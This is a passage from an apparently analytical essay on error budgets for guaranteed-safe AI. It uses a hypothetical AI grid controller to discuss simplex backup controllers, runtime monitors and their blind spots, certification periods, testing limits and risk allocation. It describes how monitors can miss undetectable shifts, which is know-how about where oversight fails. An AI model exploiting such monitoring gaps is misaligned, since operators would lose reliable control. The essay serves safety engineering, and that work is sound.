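*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tests a neural controller on a detailed simulation of a microgrid, a small local power network. The researchers verified the baseline controller with barrier certificates, functions that mark a boundary the system provably can't cross. From these certificates, they automatically derived the rule for switching between the two controllers. The microgrid remained safe even when they attacked the neural controller.

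Either version protects the grid from a bad controller, but not necessarily from deployment shift. The decision module relies on a model and on assumed limits to outside disturbances. If conditions exceed those limits, the module may approve a dangerous plan, and the stored plan may be dangerous too. The monitor must therefore detect that conditions have exceeded the limits while the backup can still recover the grid.

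Ammann notes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the advanced controller needs checking over only a short period, at least two steps, because the backup takes over before recovery becomes impossible. For the hourly grid controller, that is at least two hours. But the backup's plan has to stay safe for longer, because a national grid has to keep supplying power and can't simply stop as a car can at the roadside or land as a drone can. The backup might plan to hold extra reserve until the human control room takes over, and the model has to be right until then.

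### Short certification periods

The same essay quotes a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to certify an AI system for a limited period. If the developers can't verify it again by the end of that period, the system would shut down or switch to a safe mode. Shorter periods make each proof easier but leave less time to produce the next one.

Suppose the grid has 18 GW of rooftop solar and adds 0.25 GW a month. A one-year certificate with a ceiling of 20 GW lapses after eight months. If the operator instead measures capacity every month and issues a new certificate with a ceiling 1 GW above the current level, ordinary growth never reaches the ceiling. The monitor only has to be accurate once a month, but the operator needs a backup ready in case a renewal fails.

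Short certificate periods protect much less against sudden changes. If there is a 1% chance per year that a new tariff abruptly changes demand, issuing twelve monthly certificates instead of one yearly certificate doesn't reduce that chance. It can only limit how long the change goes unnoticed, and only if the monthly measurements reveal it.

Each renewal also adds a chance of error. If the verifier had an independent 2 × 10^-5 chance of accepting a false claim each month, the total over twelve months would be 2.4 × 10^-4, more than the whole harm bound. The total would be much lower if most of the risk came from a possible flaw in the verifier that would affect all twelve certificates. Dividing the year's risk among the months is a separate choice.

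### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A certificate usually depends on several conditions, so a monitor has to combine evidence about all of them. Ruchkin and colleagues tested ways to do this with a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. The verified guarantee assumed that the vehicle's position and heading lay in the region where verification had succeeded, and that the vehicle moved as the model predicted. A fin jammed in a third of the runs, on average, which broke the second assumption.

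One monitor tracked many guesses about the vehicle's position and heading and reported what fraction of them fell inside the verified region. The other tested whether the last four observations fitted the model. The researchers adjusted each monitor so that its output approximated a probability, then combined the two. They evaluated 3,880 predictions from 194 runs, repeatedly tuning the methods on half of the data and testing them on the other half.

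| Confidence based on | Average calibration error | Largest overconfidence | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position monitor alone | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product of the two | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Square of the product | 0.239 | −0.044 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.807 |
| Logistic regression | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |
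| Bayesian updating | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.917 |

Calibration error is the gap between the stated confidence and how often the vehicle stayed safe. Overconfidence is the same gap counted only where the confidence was too high, and a negative value means the confidence was too low throughout. The ranking score is the probability that a safe moment receives higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5.

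The last two methods need data from running both monitors together, while the product needs only their separate outputs. The product treats the assumptions as independent. A shared cause of failure makes it more conservative, although Ruchkin and colleagues write that it is conservative except when the assumptions fail from a shared cause. If each assumption holds with probability 0.9, the product is 0.81, but if they always fail together, both hold with probability 0.9. The product is too high only when the failures tend to happen at different times, and even then both assumptions in this example hold with probability at least 0.8, by the union bound.

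These results are good enough for an alarm but not for a term in the error budget. The lowest average calibration error, 0.079, is about 4,000 times the deployment-shift share. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision about safety. When an assumption failed, the vehicle stayed safe in only 6% of cases, so treating every failed assumption as harm would have been only slightly pessimistic. A power grid with 20.1 GW of solar would probably stay safe much more often after an assumption failed.

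### Shifts that leave no trace

*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, an earlier position paper by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, explains why some failures are hard to monitor. In its example, an underwater vehicle's guarantee concerns its true distance from an obstacle, but the vehicle can measure this distance only with sonar. Murky water can make the sonar miss obstacles, report ones that aren't there and misjudge distances at the same time. A monitor that relies on the same sonar could be wrong too.

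The grid's solar register has a similar weakness. If households install panels without registering them, the register may show 19 GW when the true capacity is 21 GW. Other data, such as aerial photographs or lower midday demand, could reveal this shift.

Other shifts don't appear in any sensor data until it is too late. Suppose a manufacturer updates the software in a million home batteries, and the new version disconnects them all if the grid's frequency drops below a certain level. Until the frequency drops that far, the batteries behave exactly as before.

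No monitor can detect such a change from operating data, however advanced its software. If d is the total variation distance between what the monitor records with and without the shift, then:

P(alarm with the shift) ≤ P(alarm without the shift) + d

For the batteries, d is zero until the frequency drops. A monitor that gives a false alarm in 1% of years would therefore raise the alarm in only 1% of years with the faulty update and miss the shift in the other 99%. If such an update has a 1% chance of arriving during the year, missed detection alone contributes 0.0099, almost 500 times the share.

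The operator would have to create a trace deliberately. A laboratory could test a sample of batteries with a simulated drop in frequency after every update, and the regulator could require manufacturers to announce updates before releasing them. The monitor would then depend on manufacturers announcing every update, including those they consider too minor to mention.

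## Which errors can carry an honest number

A real grid operator would need a basis for figures such as the 1% chance of a faulty battery update, because the reliability of the total depends on where those figures come from.

### Four grades of support

A number in the error budget can have one of four grades of support:

- Measured frequency: someone has counted the failures in a known number of comparable trials.
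- Theorem under stated assumptions: the number follows by proof from assumptions that anyone can read, and it fails if they fail.
- Structured expert judgement: several people who know the system state their probabilities separately and give reasons, under a procedure fixed in advance. Ideally, the organisers also score them on questions with known answers.
- No defensible number: no count, theorem or scored judgement rules out a value many times larger.

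A theorem can give a number that is valid but too large to use. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes calculating the risk from a trained classifier by adding its measured error to a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the classifier can do on new cases. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, provided the new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. For deep neural networks, the bounds the paper discusses were still orders of magnitude above the measured errors.

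Bishop and colleagues expect expert judgement to keep an important role because engineers can rarely be certain of a safety claim, and much of the doubt comes from limited knowledge. But scoring experts works only for moderate probabilities. To confirm at 95% confidence that experts are right at least 99.998% of the time when they claim to be 99.998% sure, an assessor would need to check about 150,000 such claims and find all of them correct.

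The grade therefore depends on both the error and the size of the number. For example, ten years of demand records give measured support for a limit of one large departure in 1,250 evenings, but not for the limit of one in 18 million that the in-model share required.

### How far testing can go

Suppose the regulator wants to show by trial that the yearly probability of a death is at most ε = 10^-5, with a confidence parameter of δ = 10^-5. The two add up to 2 × 10^-5, one share of the budget. If the true probability is just above ε, the chance of n years without a death is about e^(−εn). The trial must be long enough to bring this chance down to δ:

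n = ln(1/δ) / ε = 11.5 / 10^-5 ≈ 1.15 million years

Thirty grids running the same controller would each need 38,000 years. A single death during the trial would make even that too short.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli found the same obstacle in aviation. A system that fails with probability 10^-9 per ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would still take 114,000 years on average.

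Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

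Simulation is much faster. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each input took a tenth of a second to test, a system with one input per hour would need only 31.7 years of testing to meet their target. The grid controller makes one decision an hour, so at that speed a simulated year takes about 15 minutes. A thousand computers could simulate 1.15 million years in 12 days. Butler and Finelli thought such cases too rare to help with aircraft, whose control software handles ten or more inputs per second.

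But those simulated years take place in the world model, so they can support an estimate only of the in-model risk p. Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output was right. On the grid, the oracle would be the formal specification, which would accept the power cut that killed the man on the ventilator.

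Another way to get around the limit is to multiply the failure probabilities of two safeguards, which requires evidence that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that testing can't provide this evidence at very low failure rates. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would estimate the joint failure rate at about one in 10 billion hours, which is a thousand times too low. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, where joint failures were frequent enough to count, and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

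Littlewood and Strigini concluded in a 1993 paper that no method existed for showing that complex software meets such requirements. They did not think the requirements were excessive, because a rate of 10^-9 per hour still gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Other authors often credit them with a fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5 failures per demand, but in 2011 they denied having set one. How low a failure rate engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it, and what people know about similar systems.

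Engineers disagree about what to do when a requirement is beyond that limit. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of very low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that numbers are important for showing that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and that engineers can obtain them in at least one meaningful case, but probably not all. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

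Many standards rely instead on good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini point out that good practice is evidence that software has no faults, not that it fails at a particular low rate. This matters for the grid because its terms for world-model error and verifier unsoundness are also probabilities that something is imperfect. The right kind of evidence for the verifier would be a record of how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting it.

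### Grading p and the four errors

Most of the errors have parts with different grades of support:

| Term and part | Best available support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| In-model risk p | Theorem | Applies only inside the world model |
| World model: ordinary evening demand | Measured frequency | Records are too short for rare evenings |
| World model: flow of power through lines | Expert judgement, backed by well-tested physics | Nobody can score experts at 99.998% |
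| World model: δ in the Bayesian bound | Theorem | The true theory must be on the list |
| World model: behaviour nobody has modelled or recorded | No defensible number | Nothing to count |
| Specification: wrongly formalised rules | Measured frequency | The lowest error rates are near 1%, and for other kinds of text |
| Specification: omitted harms | No defensible number | Nobody has a complete list to compare with |
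| Verifier: sampling error in simulations | Theorem | The model must give every event a probability |
| Verifier: bugs that a proof triggers by accident | Measured frequency, if someone rechecks enough certificates | Past proofs must resemble the new one |
| Verifier: bugs that an AI prover exploits | Expert judgement | Depends on what the AI knows about the checker |
| Shift: gradual changes such as solar growth | Measured frequency | Growth must continue roughly as before |
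| Shift: unprecedented changes | No defensible number | No past cases |

Disputed harms are missing from the table because they need a decision and not a probability.

The estimate of in-model risk has the best support, although its proof also uses measured frequencies, such as how often generators fail. Verifier unsoundness comes next, because experts can at least examine arguments about its hardest part. Each of the other three errors includes a part that has no defensible number.

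A total can't be better supported than its weakest term. If p is proven to be 10^-6 and the chance of an omitted harm is guessed to be 10^-3, the total of about 10^-3 is also a guess. Improving the proof would refine p without making the total more trustworthy.

### *Probing the Improbable*

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a general version of this point about scientific reports that put a tiny probability on a catastrophe. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the report's argument is sound. Their reasoning has five steps:

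1. The report gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. It can't give P(X), because no argument can fully allow for the chance that it is itself flawed.
2. By the rules of probability, P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A), where ¬A means that the argument is unsound.
3. Arguments that look sound have hidden flaws quite often, so P(¬A) is rarely tiny.
4. If the argument is unsound, it gives no reason to think that P(X | ¬A) is as low as the reported figure.
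5. When P(X | A) is extremely small, most of P(X) therefore comes from the second product.

In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If the chance that the report is flawed is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000, the risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

The third step uses retraction rates. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so these rates are a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws.

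A physics example is closer to a safety certificate. Before the American particle collider RHIC started up, an analysis with about 30 steps put the risk of its creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10^-9 per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, more than a million times the estimated risk. The safety argument did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years.

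Their corrected estimate was lower still, below 10^-12 per year. The case therefore supports the third step, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. How much a flaw matters depends on P(X | ¬A).

Now suppose the grid has a certified risk of 10^-6 and a 10^-3 chance that something in the argument fails:

| Probability of a death if the argument fails | Total risk for the year |
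|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^-3 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 × 10^-4 |
| 0.001 | 2.0 × 10^-6 |

The certified figure hardly affects the first two rows. If a failed argument is assumed always to lead to a death, the formula gives nearly the same result as the union bound, with all four errors combined in P(¬A). To meet the harm bound of 10^-4, the operator must show that a failed argument leads to a death less than about 10% of the time. This is much easier to show than 99.998% confidence in the world model, and a tested handover to the control room might support it. The operator would also need evidence that P(¬A) is 10^-3.

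### Replies to the argument

For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. They reject it for extreme probabilities, because if a certificate puts the risk at one in a million, almost any other estimate would be higher.

Even if some doubt always remains, further work can help, because a second argument can cover cases where the first one fails. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, for example, gave three reasons not to worry about black holes. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, so the Earth would have captured natural ones long ago. And if that was wrong too, dangerous ones would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. But separate arguments can share a false assumption,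 just as two proof checkers can share a bug.

The argument could also seem to forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism for this, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The pencil objection has little force in the case of a grid controller, because it is well known how a power cut can kill people.

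Their own argument might also be flawed. They point out that even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% gives a risk of about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

A defender of guaranteed-safe AI could better reply that retracted biology papers are a poor comparison for machine-checked proofs. Ord and colleagues divide soundness into the adequacy of the background theory, the adequacy of the model derived from it, and the correctness of the calculations. They suggest a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation, partly because 1–2% of drug doses in hospitals are wrong. A proof checker repeats every step, so its error rate should be far lower, but it doesn't test whether the theory or the model is adequate. In their example of a model failure, the designers of the 1954 Castle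 Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction of lithium-7. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the prediction would have been just as wrong with perfect arithmetic.

The argument is more useful for rejecting small numbers than for replacing them. Retraction rates can provide a *lower* limit on the chance of a flaw, which is enough to show that a certified 10^-6 is too optimistic, but a harm bound needs an *upper* limit, and the paper doesn't provide one. Ord and colleagues say that people have very little idea what value to give P(X | ¬A) for a collider.

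Making the certified figure smaller doesn't help. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the CERN analysis, once spoke of a black-hole risk below 10^-40. The difference between 10^-40 and 10^-20 doesn't matter to a judge who thinks there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the physics is wrong.

Ord and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the chance of a flaw. Independent groups can repeat the calculation, and a team of devil's advocates can look for ways the disaster could happen. Engineers can also check whether a model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. A grid model that underestimates ordinary voltage dips is unlikely to be right about blackouts, although it could pass this check and still be wrong about them.

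### Completeness uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in NUREG-1855, its guidance on using risk analyses in decisions. Parameter uncertainty concerns the values that go into a model, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty concerns which model is right. Completeness uncertainty concerns risks the analysis leaves out, either by choice or because nobody knows about them.

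Ord and colleagues criticise the common division into model and parameter uncertainty as too crude, because it has no place for calculation errors or for failures of the background theory. The regulator's third category partly answers this, since an unknown physical effect can count as a missing risk. Neither scheme covers everything in the grid budget:

| Term | Closest category in NUREG-1855 | Closest category in Ord and colleagues |
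|---|---|---|
| In-model risk p | Parameter, where the model allows a range of values | None, since p assumes a sound argument |
| World-model error | Model, or completeness if a whole mechanism is missing | Theory or model |
| Specification gap | Completeness | None |
| Verifier unsoundness | None | Calculation |
| Deployment shift | Completeness, if nobody foresaw the change | None |

The collider analysis has no specification gap because physicists could ask directly whether the collider would destroy the Earth. The grid's engineers, by contrast, need a formal substitute for the harm.

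The fourth grade is hardest to avoid for completeness uncertainty. Analysts can often put an upper limit on a risk they know they have left out. For risks nobody has thought of, nuclear engineers rely on safety margins and several layers of protection instead of a calculation. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the same problem for self-driving cars and other systems in open environments. They use "ontological" uncertainty to mean what is missing from a specification because its designers did not or could not foresee the conditions.

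### The dispute over numerical confidence

If experts must judge some of the terms, a formal method for combining their judgements might not make the result more reliable. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reproduced the published examples where possible, then changed the inputs to see whether the results remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example unsuitable for testing.

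In the original example, a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. In one test, Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, but the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. For a grid, the calculated confidence would hardly change even if the specification almost certainly omitted some hazard.

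Another test used an argument about 21 hazards. When the evidence on one of them changed from good to very bad, confidence in safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because good evidence about the other hazards masked the problem. Describing 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, lowered confidence to 0.08.

The union bound avoids the masking problem. If the doubt about one necessary premise is 0.9, the total is at least 0.9, however good the other premises are. Dividing a hazard into parts can't reduce the total either, if the estimates are consistent. But Graydon and Holloway also object that nobody has a trustworthy source for the input numbers, and this objection applies equally to the union bound. They want evidence that different analysts get similar results and that systems with low calculated confidence have more accidents. Nobody could carry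 out the second check on a grid that is supposed to kill someone less than once in 10,000 years.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these counterexamples arise because the methods combine an argument's logic and its strength in one calculation. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first look for objections and decide whether the argument is logically sound. An argument that depends on a hazard list in which reviewers have 0.1% confidence would fail at that stage. Reviewers calculate confidence only for sound arguments. In the hazard-list example, the method gives 76.5% confidence in safety if confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% if it is 99.9%.

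Two American disasters illustrate the case for and against numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, a misunderstanding that a number could have prevented. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather.

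Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using numbers for limited purposes, such as comparing two arguments or deciding how much effort a less dangerous system deserves. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation about the same kind of assessment, states that probabilistic doubt should help assessors keep track of the weak and strong parts of an argument but not determine the overall decision.

This is a sensible use of numbers, and Graydon and Holloway's evidence doesn't count against it. But in an error budget, the total determines whether the controller may run, and the required confidence is 99.998%, where the published examples use figures such as 85% or 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for claims that themselves contain a probability, as some nuclear claims do, but those probabilities need their own evidence and theory. Neither side of the dispute offers a way to get 99.998% from judgement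 alone.

### A rough number or a blank

People will read a blank as zero, which is the strongest argument against leaving the weakest terms blank, even though doing so may seem more honest. Suppose the operator's report gives 2 × 10^-5 each for p, the world model, the verifier and deployment shift, and nothing for the specification gap. Anyone who adds up the column gets 8 × 10^-5, which is below the harm bound. A summary for a minister will probably contain only that total, in which case the term people know least about has no effect on the decision.

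A regulator who refuses to estimate the specification gap must still either approve the AI controller or leave the human control room in charge. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with experts' rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also an option. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials, yet somebody had to decide whether to launch.

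Littlewood and Strigini add that disagreements about safety practices are disagreements about what is likely, so probabilities are the natural way to discuss them. They consider it a benefit of the method if the calculation shows little reason for confidence before a system enters service. Some practitioners they respect disagree, and think that demanding such numbers wastes resources and tempts people to delude themselves.

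An expert who knows that a source of error has a 2 × 10^-5 share of the budget can easily arrive at 2 × 10^-5 as the estimate, and a few years later an engineer may copy the figure as though someone had measured it. Graydon and Holloway warn that readers may trust a number more than an equally uncertain description in words. One precaution is to ask for the estimate before telling the expert the size of the share.

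Rough numbers are also much safer for rejecting a harm bound than for accepting one. Suppose four experts estimate the yearly probability of a death from an omitted harm at 10^-4, 10^-3, 10^-2 and 10^-1. The average of estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand would mean very little. But even the lowest is five times the specification's share and equals the whole harm bound of 10^-4, so none of the four could support that bound.

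## Dividing the budget and stating the result

Money can bring a risk down to a chosen level only if somebody can tell when it has got there. So before dividing anything, the grid operator should set aside the terms that have no defensible number. Suppose it gives 7 × 10^-5 of the 10^-4 harm bound to three terms that it can calculate or test, and leaves 3 × 10^-5 as room for everything else. The three terms are:

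- the in-model risk p;
- the chance that the verifier accepts a false certificate by accident;
- the chance that conditions leave the declared range in a way somebody has foreseen, and the handover to the human control room then fails.

### Shares that minimise cost

An equal split doesn't account for some risks being much cheaper to reduce than others. Suppose that reaching a share q_i costs c_i/q_i, so halving a share doubles its cost. Testing costs roughly follow this pattern, because halving the limit takes about twice as many trials without a failure. The operator wants the shares that add up to Q at the lowest total cost.

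Enlarging a share by a tiny amount saves c_i/q_i² per unit of risk. If that rate were higher for one term than for another, moving a little risk to it would lower the total cost. At the cheapest division the rates are therefore all equal, which makes each share proportional to the square root of its c_i:

q_i = Q × √c_i / (√c_1 + √c_2 + … )

Let c be 1 for rechecking certificates, 4 for reducing p and 16 for testing handovers. The square roots are 1, 2 and 4, so the shares are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 of the total, or 1 × 10^-5, 2 × 10^-5 and 4 × 10^-5. The cost is 49/Q, which is 22% less than the 63/Q for equal shares.

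The operator doesn't need to know the costs precisely. If testing handovers turned out to cost twice as much as expected, these shares would cost only 3% more than the best ones.

The rule for dividing the budget changes if the effort needed to reduce each error term follows a different curve. A simulation that must support a limit ε with confidence parameter δ needs about ln(1/δ)/ε years without a violation. The earlier figure of 576,000 years used ε = 2 × 10^-5 and δ = 10^-5. Cutting δ to 2.1 × 10^-6 and raising ε by the same amount keeps the sum at 3 × 10^-5 but needs only 469,000 years. Reducing δ requires little extra simulation here, so δ should get a small share of the budget.

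### Iterative risk allocation

Control engineers face the same problem inside a single model. In chance-constrained control, a planner looks for the best plan whose probability of breaking any limit stays below a set maximum. The union bound lets the planner divide that maximum among the individual limits and time steps. *Joint Chance Constraints in AC Optimal Power Flow* (2018) describes equal shares as a common choice that tends to give very conservative results.

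Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, explain the waste with a racing car. A driver who keeps the same distance from the wall everywhere loses time at the corners and gains nothing on the straights. A better driver cuts close at the corners, where the risk saves time, and stays well clear elsewhere. Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, finds such a division by repetition:

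1. Give every time step an equal share of the total risk.
2. Find the best plan that keeps each step within its share.
3. Where the plan uses less risk than its share allows, cut the share part of the way down to the risk used.
4. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps that use their whole share.
5. Plan again, and stop when the result no longer improves.

No round can make the plan worse, because step 3 removes only unused risk and step 4 only loosens limits. The algorithm can still end with a division that isn't the best.

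Ono and Williams tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay close to the seabed with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. The vehicle's average height score was 55.2, where lower is better, compared with 99.3 for an older and very cautious method. The actual chance of a collision was 3.7%. A sampling method scored 51.1, but it took over 100 times as long and its collision risk was 8.5%, which is above the limit. Across 237 random problems in Ono and Williams's *Iterative Risk Allocation*, the average cost was 0.09, compared with 0.35 for the cautious method.

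Those gains don't isolate the effect of the shares, because the older method uses a looser bound than the union bound. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, directly compared equal shares with iterative allocation for a spacecraft docking with another. The true risk was far below the permitted 3% with equal shares and very close to 3% with iterative allocation. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, say that when the planner also chooses how the controller reacts to disturbances, alternating between shares and controller may not converge even to a local optimum. They instead let the planner pick from a list of ready-made controllers, so that it can choose the shares at the same time.

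The savings on a power grid look smaller as a share of total cost. Jia, Hug and Shen (2020), in *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF*, planned 24 time steps on a standard test grid with wind farms, allowing a 5% chance at each step that any monitored line would overload. They gave each line a share in proportion to how often it was likely to exceed its limit, and also corrected for overloads that coincide. Generating the power cost 32,273 units, against 33,124 with equal shares and 30,863 with no joint limit on overloads. Compared with equal shares, the total cost fell by 2.6% and the extra cost of the safety limit fell by 38%. They attribute more of the gain to the shares than to the correction.

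Dividing the grid controller's p of 2 × 10^-5 equally among the hours of the year allows 2.3 × 10^-9 per hour. If only 760 winter hours carry any noticeable risk, each could be allowed 2.6 × 10^-8, eleven times as much. If forecast errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 GW, this larger allowance would reduce the reserve needed in those hours only from about 5.9 GW to 5.4 GW.

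The algorithm also depends on step 3, where a model calculates how much of each share the plan has used. Nobody can calculate this for a harm that the specification omits, so the method can divide p among hours but can't divide the harm bound between p and the specification gap.

Moving shares of the budget after seeing results is harmless if a model calculates the risk exactly. But if the evidence is a statistical test, the operator should fix ε and δ before the data arrive, because a limit chosen to fit the data no longer has the stated confidence.

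*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that engineers carry out by hand. BMW used the framework for a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. Each hazard scenario gets a provisional share, and engineers can later shift risk between scenarios within limits. In an illustrative example, a vehicle stuck between two lanes leads to 1.1 × 10^-6 severe or fatal injuries per hour, several times the total budget for all scenarios. No reallocation could bring that within the budget, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it.

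### Linked shares

The square-root rule assumes that the operator can reduce one term without changing another. On the grid, several terms move together.

Widening the world model, for example, reduces the doubt about containment but raises p. Suppose the engineers could put numbers on both effects:

| Largest departure from forecast that the model allows | Doubt that the model is wide enough | In-model risk p | Sum |
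|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-3 |
| 5.5 GW | 10^-4 | 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-4 |
| 5.75 GW | 3.2 × 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-5 | 6.3 × 10^-5 |
| 6 GW | 10^-5 | 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-4 |

Even at the best width, 5.75 GW, the sum exceeds the 4 × 10^-5 that two equal shares of the harm bound would allow. About 0.2 GW of extra reserve would bring the sum down to that limit.

In practice, nobody can honestly fill in the second column. A workable rule is to widen the model until p reaches its share of the budget. The operator then gets as much protection against world-model error as that share allows, without claiming to know how much protection that is.

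Likewise, a stricter monitor misses fewer exits but puts the backup in charge more often. Suppose the backup is a program with ten times the main controller's hourly risk, and the chance of an exit is 1% per year:

| Exits the monitor misses | Time the backup is in charge | p, including the backup | Risk from missed exits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 2.2 × 10^-5 | 2 × 10^-5 | 4.2 × 10^-5 |
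| 0.1% | 5% | 2.9 × 10^-5 | 1 × 10^-5 | 3.9 × 10^-5 |
| 0.05% | 10% | 3.8 × 10^-5 | 0.5 × 10^-5 | 4.3 × 10^-5 |

Only the first tightening is worthwhile. Somebody has to be responsible for the total, because an engineer responsible only for deployment shift would choose the last row, where the total is highest. Werling and colleagues warn of the same problem in cars, where a system that reacts more readily to one dangerous scenario may brake for no reason during the rest of the drive.

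### Three ways to report a missing number

A *conditional guarantee* is a harm bound that holds only if named assumptions are true. It is the easiest of the three to defend, because the operator claims only what the evidence supports. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more. Conditions work best when somebody can check them. For example, the operator can check "Rooftop solar stays below 20 GW" by measuring capacity every month. The condition "The specification omits no harm" is close to useless, because people would discover that it was false only when somebody died.

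The number also depends on whether the result is worded as a joint or a conditional probability. The union bound limits the probability that a death occurs *and* none of the unnumbered failures does. If that probability is 7 × 10^-5, the probability of a death *given* that none of those failures occurs can be higher, because it equals the first probability divided by the probability that none of them occurs. If the divisor is 0.5, the result is 1.4 × 10^-4, which is over the harm bound.

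A *residual term* is a symbol for the unknown part of the sum, as in 7 × 10^-5 + r. Readers are less likely to mistake r for zero than a blank, and they can calculate how small r must be to meet a harm bound. For a bound of 10^-4, r must be at most 3 × 10^-5. But the symbol doesn't help a regulator judge whether r is that small.

A *range from expert judgement* does help, and it shows how far the experts disagree, but people may quote the middle of the range as an estimate. Barrett and colleagues suggest a variation on the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert forecasts, with language models in place of the experts. Other people could then repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning, which would improve on an unexplained number. But ten copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and a narrow range would then be misleading.

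Some developers keep such terms out of the calculation. The BMW framework handles software faults through development standards and relies on monitoring cars in use to catch hazards its engineers overlooked. This is sensible engineering, but the calculated risk then leaves out those faults and hazards, though its name suggests it includes them.

The best report for the grid uses conditions for anything the operator can check and symbols for the rest, with the experts' range beside a symbol wherever experts have given one.

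### A safety case for automated driving

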